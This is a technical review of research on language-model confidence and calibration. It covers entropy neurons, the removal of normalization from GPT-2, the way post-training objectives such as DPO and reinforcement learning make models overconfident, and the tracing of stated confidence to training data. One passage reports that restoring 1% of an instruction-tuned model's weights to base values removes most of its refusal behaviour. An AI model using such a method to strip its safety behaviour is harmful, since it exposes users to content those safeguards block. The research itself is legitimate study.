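### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues also studied repeated text, where high confidence is usually justified. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, since it could predict each token by copying from the first. The average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

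They then capped each neuron's activation in the second copy at its average in the first. Capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Capping two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy, so not all entropy neurons flatten predictions. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

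The neuron's behaviour depended partly on earlier layers. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled one such head by making it attend only to the first token of the text, and the neuron's average activation in the repeated passage dropped from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation was about 8. The neuron therefore responded mostly to a general sign of repetition rather than to the particular token being copied.

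This limits what one can conclude from the neuron's own weights. An identical neuron in a model with different induction heads could be much less active on the same text, which would leave the prediction sharper.

### Newer models and other components

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, identified neurons with the same signature in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. These neurons made up at most 0.15% of the neurons in the last MLP. But in Llama-3-8B they had smaller output weights than others in the layer, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped large weights as a criterion and selected neurons by low LogitVar and by the share of their output weights in the null space.

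Small output weights aren't very surprising in a Llama model. Each neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which is linear in the input, so scaling up the linear term's weights and scaling down the output weights by the same factor doesn't change the model's function. A ReLU unit can be rescaled in a similar way.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect copying rather than entropy. They used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Ablating the neurons changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither) in only 0.1% to 1% of cases. That was still a larger effect than 91% to 99% of random sets of neurons had, depending on the model. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither source switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2%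 for random sets. But only 0.5% of the answers based on the model's own knowledge did so, fewer than the 0.9% for random sets.

These results are weak evidence about confidence. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and in a model like Llama a pure change of scale can't change which token that is. Any change in the answers must have come from other ways the neurons affect the ranking of the logits. The study shows that neurons with this signature exist in newer models, but not how much they change those models' entropy.

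Confidence also depends on layers before the last. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, as if the model had ended there. On multiple-choice questions, Phi-2's accuracy levelled off at about layer 26 of 31. Its expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, while accuracy barely changed. They saw similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

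They also removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values and found only minor changes in ECE, which they took as a sign that the null space contributes little to calibration. But entropy neurons act through the denominator, which the model computes before it applies the unembedding. Removing those singular values makes the null space exact but doesn't change the denominator. We would expect only a small change in ECE if entropy neurons were working normally, so the test can't show that they are unimportant.

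In a second, more informative experiment, Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers change the residual stream, then added a small amount of that average back to the stream. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing accuracy, including on questions from other subjects. The direction was not confined to the null space, which suggests that it works differently from entropy neurons. The approach did not transfer to Mistral or Llama-2, so an intervention that works in one model may have no equivalent in another.

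Attention heads also affect confidence, and a search limited to the last MLP would miss them. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) intervened on heads associated with different combinations of confidence and correctness in several language models, which improved calibration on five multiple-choice benchmarks while maintaining accuracy.

### GPT-2 without normalization

If entropy neurons act through the final normalization, removing it should stop them from working. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between removals so that it could adapt. A control model kept its normalization and received the same amount of fine-tuning. On filtered text from the Pile dataset,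 removal raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 over the best comparison model.

The three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium were the same before and after normalization was removed, and they still had large output weights and low LogitVar. Ablating all three in the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%, but ablating them in the model without normalization changed neither. The selection formula therefore finds neurons that could regulate confidence, but whether they do depends on the rest of the network.

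The models without normalization were also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

The disabled neurons seem to account for only part of the 0.33-nat drop. Three percent of 2.86 is about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the drop. This estimate is rough because weaker entropy neurons may have contributed, and replacing activations with their averages removes only their variation from token to token. Baroni and colleagues made a closer comparison in GPT-2 Small. When they ablated the top three neurons in the control model, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, at about 2.785 nats, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. If the neurons had been the only difference,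 the losses should have matched too.

Baroni and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network may regulate uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size. Fine-tuning is another possible cause, as the results for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, show. If a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, its average loss equals its average entropy, so a loss above the entropy is a rough sign of overconfidence:

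| GPT-2 XL | Original | Fine-tuned, with normalization | Fine-tuned, without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy (nats) | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| ECE | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Here fine-tuning alone lowered the entropy, and the model without normalization was less confident than the control. Most of the increase in the gap between loss and entropy also occurred in the control, although ECE rose only without normalization. Comparing only the altered model with the original would have made the missing normalization seem responsible for the whole difference. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three entropy neurons also changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

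A few texts produced much more extreme overconfidence. On unfiltered text from The Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. The difference came from three of the 10,000 samples, which contained tokens or sequences, such as certain tabs and line breaks, that did not occur in the fine-tuning text. The loss on single tokens in these samples exceeded a million nats. Logits can grow without limit in this model because it has no normalization to limit the size of the vector that reaches the unembedding.

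Neither the data nor the architecture alone explains these failures. The control was fine-tuned on the same data and did not fail, while the model without normalization behaved almost normally on the filtered text. Adding the missing tokens to the fine-tuning data might well have prevented the failures, but Baroni and colleagues did not test this.

### From one model to two

Suppose model A has an average entropy of 2.9 nats, model B has 2.5, and ablating the entropy neurons lowers both by 0.1. The neurons regulate uncertainty in both models, but they explain none of the difference between them, because the gap is still 0.4. If the ablation instead lowered A to 2.5 and B to 2.4, the gap would shrink to 0.1, and the neurons would be a good explanation for most of the original difference.

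Even this test could miss a neuron's effect if it replaces each activation with the model's own average. Suppose a neuron that flattens predictions is always highly active in A and always nearly inactive in B. It flattens all of A's predictions, but replacing its activation with A's average changes almost nothing, because the activation was already close to that average. Detecting the effect would require setting the neuron to comparable levels in both models, and it isn't obvious what counts as comparable when the networks use different scales.

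Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M whose only known difference was that one had been trained with dropout. The dropout model's unembedding had lower singular values, especially the smallest ten or so, and so a more pronounced null space. The researchers suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form. This is evidence that a training choice can shape the part of the network that these neurons use, but they did not measure whether the two models differed in entropy. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared a base model with its post-trained versions, found largely the same entropy neurons, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

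Weight norms raise a similar problem, because the same norm can have different causes. For example, two logistic regressions, A and B, might each have one weight and one feature that always equals 1. Model B, trained without weight decay on labels that are 88% 1s, has a weight of about 2 and an entropy of 0.37 nats. Model A has a weight of 1.5 and an entropy of 0.47 nats. A may have learned from noisier labels, only 82% of them 1, or from B's labels with some weight decay. The smaller weight accounts for A's extra uncertainty in both cases. Training A on B's labels would remove the difference in the first case but not in the second, where A already had those labels.

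## Why post-trained language models are more certain than their base models

Comparing the weights of two separately trained networks is hard, partly because their neurons may be in different orders. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is easier because post-training starts from the base model's weights. A neuron in one model therefore normally corresponds to the neuron in the same position in the other, and every difference between the two models arose during post-training.

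Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. Developers then often train it towards responses that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. "Instruction-tuned" is a looser term for models that have had SFT, with or without the later training.

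### Lower entropy at similar accuracy

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC-Easy), academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They rescaled the probabilities of the options to add up to 1 and divided the entropy by its maximum, so 0 means certainty and 1 means a uniform guess. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the base model:

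| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 0.235 → 0.127 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 0.268 → 0.076 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 0.215 → 0.117 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
| | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 0.736 → 0.268 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
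| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 0.188 → 0.173 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 0.362 → 0.216 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

Entropy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all nine comparisons. Mistral on MMLU is the clearest case, because its accuracy hardly changed while its entropy halved. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral also became much more accurate, so some of its extra certainty was justified, but its ECE still tripled. Entropy fell by 72% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA but by only 8% for Llama on ARC-Easy. On CommonsenseQA, Llama became less certain about 19% of the questions.

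Base models may look uncertain on multiple-choice tests because they are unfamiliar with the format. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found that base models had low confidence without worked examples in the prompt, partly because they tended not to begin their answers with an option letter. With examples, they were well calibrated. Aligned models (those trained to follow human preferences) were overconfident with or without examples, so unfamiliarity with the format can't fully explain the difference.

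The confidence that models stated in words also rose after post-training in all nine of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of this confidence fell in six and rose in three. On ARC-Easy, the base version of Llama stated an average confidence of 49.2%, far below its accuracy of 82.2%. The tuned version stated 90.4% at the same accuracy, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Post-training can therefore make one measure of a model's confidence more accurate while making another less accurate.

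### Certainty about programs that fail

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, made a similar comparison with two code-writing models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. The models wrote programs for 378 short tasks, and automatic tests determined which programs worked. For OpenCoder's failing programs, the average token probability rose from 0.87 in the base model to 0.92 in the tuned one, and the average token entropy fell from 0.475 to 0.240.

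Its confidence in working programs shifted about as much as its confidence in failing ones, so confidence became no better at telling the two groups apart. The probability that a random working program had higher confidence than a random failing one was 0.523 before tuning and 0.509 after, where 0.5 is chance. For DeepSeek-Coder, this probability rose from 0.439 to 0.565 (the 95% interval for the rise was 0.045 to 0.209). That model also became more certain about programs that failed, so a model can become more certain without its confidence becoming less informative.

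These entropies are harder to compare than those for multiple-choice questions. The base and tuned models write different programs and fail on different tasks, so each average covers different text. A tuned model that writes in a more uniform style would have lower token entropy even if it were just as uncertain about how to solve the task.

### Exposure to the text or instruction tuning

A model might be less uncertain about text it saw in pretraining. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested this with sentences from medical abstracts. Models classified each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half the sentences came from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and half came from abstracts published too recently for the models to have seen.

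They also tested Dolly, an instruction-tuned descendant of Pythia, which makes it possible to compare the effect of exposure with the effect of tuning. The maximum entropy for four options is 1.39 nats:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-7B | 25.1 | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Dolly-7B | 24.0 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-12B | 23.1 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Dolly-12B | 21.2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

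Instruction tuning affected entropy far more than exposure to the sentences in training did. It lowered entropy by 0.40 nats in the smaller model and 0.79 in the larger one, although all four models' accuracy was close to chance. In the models trained on The Pile, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Entropy differed between the two sets by a statistically significant amount in some of these models, including Pythia-7B, but Pythia's entropy stayed close to the maximum on both.

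However, this was a weak test of the effect of exposure. The Pile contained the sentences but not the labels that the models had to predict, and reading a sentence once doesn't teach a model how to classify it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also note that reliable memorization may take a hundred or more repetitions. A stronger test would use questions whose answers appeared in the training text. Instruction tuning also trains on data, so the experiment compares two uses of data rather than data with something else.

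Dolly's developers used supervised fine-tuning on written instructions and responses, with no reward training. Its overconfidence therefore can't come from a reward, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain overconfidence in all post-trained models.

### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

The training objective still affects how certain a model is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the most developed account of why base models should be calibrated. It groups a model's possible answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and takes the total probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 sampled answers are "Paris" in one form or another, the estimated confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level.

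Suppose that at confidence $c$ the model is right a fraction $a$ of the time. One could adjust it by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^\tau$ and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The average cross-entropy on these questions would change by

$$\log\big(1 - c + c\,e^\tau\big) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$, so if the model is overconfident ($c > a$), a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If $c = a$, no value of $\tau$ lowers it, because the loss is convex in $\tau$ and has its minimum at $\tau = 0$. With a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the loss is lowest at $\tau = -0.44$, which brings the confidence down to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

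The theorem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* generalises this calculation. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with $\tau$ allowed to depend on the confidence, lowers its cross-entropy on those questions. This holds for any model and any way of grouping the answers.

The theorem alone doesn't imply that pretraining produces such a model. One also has to assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn, for the questions at hand and not only for web text on average. Only weaker versions of this assumption have been proved.

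The adjustment must also be easy to learn, and it may not be, because a language model sets the probability of one token at a time. Suppose that answers beginning with "It's" mean Paris 90% of the time, and those beginning with "Possibly" 20% of the time. To make the adjustment above, the model should multiply the probability of "It's" by 0.68 and that of "Possibly" by 0.93 before rescaling. It can do this only if it can predict what it is likely to answer before writing anything, though it doesn't need to know the correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a small extra circuit could make the adjustment if such predictions were available at every token, but the idea that training finds that circuit is a conjecture.

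The experiments, which included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, support the account. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When they reasoned step by step first, they were underconfident on mathematics. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

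The researchers also tested the condition more directly by training small add-on networks to predict a Qwen2.5 base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be poor where these predictions were poor.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family of Mistral-7B models, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which suggests that DPO was responsible. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning also minimises cross-entropy. Dolly's results don't refute the theory, because it predicts calibration only on questions like those in training, and classifying medical sentences may be quite unlike the instructions on which Dolly was tuned.

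### What a reward favours

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions that look the same to the model the first is correct 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer a probability $p$, its average cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.6$. If it instead earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its average reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A model trained only on this reward does best by always giving the first answer, and its entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero. The same would happen if the first answer were correct 51% of the time.

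*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, make models more certain. Both raise the probability of responses that score better than expected, which GRPO judges by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If a response keeps even a slight advantage over many updates, its probability can get close to 1.

RLHF usually includes a penalty that stops the model short of this. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The best possible policy, meaning the distribution over responses $y$, is then

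$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. In the example above, if the reference model gives the first answer 60%, a $\beta$ of 1 raises this to 65% and a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises it to 92%. The final confidence depends on $\beta$, which a developer chooses for other reasons and which contains no information about how often the answer is right. A model trained this way could still be calibrated, but nothing in the objective favours it.

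A reward that depends on confidence as well as correctness can favour calibrated models. Suppose the reward subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). For a given answer, the average reward is then highest when the confidence equals the actual rate of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes, including some based on the Brier score. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and the pattern was similar across three models and several datasets. The problem is therefore the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

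### Preference collapse

Human preferences add another way for probabilities to become too extreme. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a prompt with two responses. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model gives the first one, and $s$ the reward model's estimate of how often people prefer it. After RLHF, the probability of the first response is

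$$\frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1 - q)(1 - s)}$$

This matches the formula for the best policy with a $\beta$ of 1.

If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, the trained model gives the first 60%. But if the reference model already gave the first 60%, the trained model gives it 69%, because the same evidence counts twice. If the reference model gives the first response 99% and 70% of people prefer the second, the trained model still gives the first 98%. The paper calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the trained model almost never gives a response that the reference model almost never gave, whatever people prefer.

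*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference collapse" for any tendency to favour one response more strongly than people do. The paper argues that this tendency spreads from preference pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

DPO could easily have this effect. Its loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

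$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. If each pair appears once in the data with a single winner, nothing in the loss for that pair reflects the 40% of people who might have chosen the other response. A classifier that gets every training example right has the same incentive to enlarge its logits.

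Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE of between 14% and 20% in four post-trained models. Further supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced it to between 2% and 7%. The fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly and had little effect on the models' scores on tests of human preference. This shows that the overconfidence is reversible, but not that preference collapse caused it. A more direct test would check whether the models that exaggerate human preferences most are also the most overconfident on factual questions.

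Dividing all the logits by a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. Part of the change from post-training therefore acts like a uniform increase in the scale of the logits, and the rest varies from question to question.

The sample exaggerates how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GLM-4-9B, another post-trained model, had an expected calibration error below 0.09 on all four classification tasks. Post-training doesn't always damage calibration, and its effect may depend heavily on the developer's method.

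Reward models may also add a bias toward confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they often score confident responses higher, whether or not the responses are correct. If so, even a perfectly optimised policy would learn to sound confident. This could raise stated confidence without changing the probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

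### Changing the objective and keeping the data

A base model and its post-trained version differ in both training data and objective, so comparing them can't separate the two. Xie and colleagues came closer by training copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same seven tasks for 1,600 steps with three different objectives. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label or, for longer answers, by the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The separation score is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

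| Training | Accuracy (%) | Separation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, while GRPO and DPO improved it much less with the same data. The results only partly support the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, because calibration error fell under both and only DPO lowered the separation score. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident.

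The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning damaged it, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage because the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, and cross-entropy trains a model to match the frequency of "Yes" and "No" on such questions. A stronger experiment would start from a base model and apply each objective to the same data.

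In another of their experiments, the model looked up information whenever its confidence in an answer to a trivia question fell below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so fewer than 6% of its answers had a confidence between those two values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so about 82% of the answers were in that range.

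### Do entropy neurons explain the gap?

Explaining the sharper predictions by the training objective doesn't show which weights changed to produce them. Entropy neurons are natural candidates because they flatten or sharpen predictions through the final normalization. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* looked for them in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In the last MLP of each model, it took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, then picked the ten of these that favoured individual tokens least.

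The paper ruled these neurons out because the base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily. The shared neurons also had similar ratios between the size of their output weights and the logarithm of their LogitVar, which measures how unevenly a neuron affects the tokens. But this evidence doesn't justify ruling them out, because a neuron's effect depends on both its output weights and its activation, and the comparison covers only the weights. Suppose a neuron's output is perpendicular to the part of the residual stream that determines the logits, and twice as long. It then has the effect of a temperature of 2.24. If post-training changes earlier layers so that the neuron is half as active, the effective temperature drops to 1.41, even though the neuron's output weights stay the same. Logits that would be (4, 2, 0) without the neuron then give an entropy of 0.66 nats instead of 0.88. The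 induction-head experiment in GPT-2 Small shows that such a change is possible, since disabling one attention head halved an entropy neuron's activation.

The selection rule may also miss some relevant neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than other neurons in the layer, so a rule that keeps only the quarter with the largest output weights would exclude many of them. Ablating the neurons in both models and comparing the change in entropy would be more informative than comparing lists of neurons. Still, the overlap makes it unlikely that post-training created a new set of entropy neurons or rewired the outputs of the old ones.

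### Swapping weights between the two models

A more general test is to move weights from one model to the other and measure entropy. Suppose replacing the last four layers of the base Mistral model with their post-trained versions lowered its entropy on MMLU from 0.68 to 0.50, and putting the base layers into the post-trained model raised its entropy from 0.33 to 0.45. (These effects are hypothetical.) This would meet both halves of Hesslow's test, since adding the supposed cause sharpens one model's predictions and removing it flattens the other's. The layers would account for 0.18 of the 0.35 gap when added to the base model and 0.12 when removed from the post-trained model. The two figures differ because the layers' effect depends on the rest of the network.

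One can also move all the weights part of the way:

$$w(\alpha) = w_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(w_{\text{post}} - w_{\text{base}})$$

The interpolated model is the base model at $\alpha = 0$ and the post-trained model at $\alpha = 1$. Measuring entropy and accuracy at several values of $\alpha$ in between would show whether they change together. If accuracy improved only early on the path but entropy kept falling, the later part of the change would be making the model more certain without adding knowledge.

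A weight swap is informative only if the mixed model still works. A damaged network may give nearly equal logits to every answer, which would raise its entropy for reasons unrelated to post-training. Accuracy therefore has to hold steady, and swapping the same number of randomly chosen weights should change entropy less.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* has some evidence about which layer swaps are likely to work. In experiments on true and false statements, it replaced the internal activations of one model with those of the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-trained layers at the end of a base model might therefore work well, because they would receive the base model's activations. Base layers at the end of a post-trained model may not be able to use the activations they receive, so a rise in entropy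 there would be harder to interpret.

### Finding the weights that matter

Testing every possible set of weights would take far too long, so one needs a way to search. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, developed a method that learns a ranking. When they apply it to a post-trained model and its base, every row of every weight matrix receives a score, and a mask $\alpha$ determines how far each row moves back towards its base value:

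$$w = w_{\text{post}} + \alpha \odot (w_{\text{base}} - w_{\text{post}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each row has its own entry in the mask. At each training step, the method draws a random number $k$ and makes the mask entries add up to $k$, with most of that total going to the highest-scoring rows. It then measures the behaviour of interest and adjusts the scores so that rows rank higher if restoring them changes that behaviour more. Because $k$ varies, a single ranking has to work for small and large sets of rows, and each small set is contained in the larger ones.

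Arora and colleagues used the method to study refusal rather than confidence. When they restored 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base values, a score for how fully the model complied with harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 84.0%, while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. Expected Gradients, an older attribution method, raised the compliance score to 59.5% with the same number of weights and damaged the model's ability to follow instructions more.

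The same search could use entropy as its target. Entropy is a smooth function of the weights, so the search would not need reinforcement learning, as it did for refusal. But a search that only maximised entropy would favour rows that damage the model when restored. A better target would be the base model's probabilities for each question's options, with a separate check that accuracy does not drop.

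The refusal result also shows how such a search can mislead. The base model, prompted to behave like an assistant, scored only 52.7% for compliance. The mixed model complied more than either of the models it came from, so restoring those weights did more than bring back the base model's behaviour. A search for weights that control confidence could likewise produce a model with higher entropy than the base model, and the weights it found would then not measure what post-training had changed.

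Even a successful search would not show which stage of post-training caused the overconfidence. SFT and DPO versions of Mistral-7B are available separately, so one could run the search between the base model and the SFT version, and again between the SFT and DPO versions. If DPO caused most of the overconfidence, the second search should find weights that can be restored to their SFT values to improve calibration without losing what the model learned from supervised fine-tuning.

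## Stated confidence traced to documents and to circuits

The confidence that a language model states can depend more on which model it is than on whether its answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In this table, accuracy comes from the version of the task with no background information, and the other columns combine four versions:

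| Model | Average stated confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with being right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 | 76% |

Differences between models account for about 61% of the variance in stated confidence when the six models are weighted equally. Within any one model, correctness accounts for at most 7% of the variance. Gemini and DeepSeek stated almost the same average confidence, although Gemini was right more than three times as often.

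The task probably exaggerates the problem. Lee chose texts in which the obvious cue is misleading, so a model that relies on the cue may well be most confident when it is wrong. The correlations come from only three texts on one topic, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

The high numbers also depend on the form of the question. When Lee asked for a probability for each of the three possible writers, DeepSeek's distributions had an average entropy of 1.11 bits. A distribution that gives one of three options 88% has at most 0.65 bits. DeepSeek therefore expressed much more uncertainty in this format than when it stated a single number.

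GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model about two years older, but stated much lower confidence. Lee suggests that OpenAI may have trained for this deliberately. Nobody outside the company can trace the change to particular documents, because the training data are private. Studies that trace stated confidence to its sources therefore use smaller, more open models.

### Two kinds of training document

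*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* introduced the TracVC method and applied it mainly to OLMo models, whose training data are public. The model answers a question from one of five datasets. Then, in response to a second prompt, it states the probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer is correct.

For each question, a search engine retrieves the ten training documents that best match the words of the question and answer (content-related) and the ten that best match the words of the request for a probability and the model's reply (confidence-related). It searches the pretraining and post-training data separately.

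TracVC then scores each document $d$ by comparing two gradients:

$$\psi(d) = \cos\big(\nabla \ell(d),\ \nabla \ell(q, a, p, c)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a text, and the second text consists of the question $q$, the answer $a$, the request $p$ and the stated confidence $c$. A positive score means that a small training step on the document would also make the second text more probable. The score is a simpler version of the influence function, without the Hessian.

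Each question gives 100 pairs of one content-related and one confidence-related document. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content-related document scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence-related document does. These are the ratios over all five datasets:

| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Both, leaving out $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
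| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Content-related documents won 44% of the pairs at a ratio of 0.78 and 59% at a ratio of 1.42. The paper concludes that OLMo2-13B may imitate how people express certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant material. For one question, about the genre of Foxy Brown, confidence-related documents scored above 0.3 in OLMo-7B, so the smaller models were also affected.

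The paper suggests that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial phrases. One 13B model is weak evidence for an effect of size, especially since the two 7B models also differ from each other. The two OLMo2 models had the same supervised fine-tuning data but different preference data, and different mathematics problems in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

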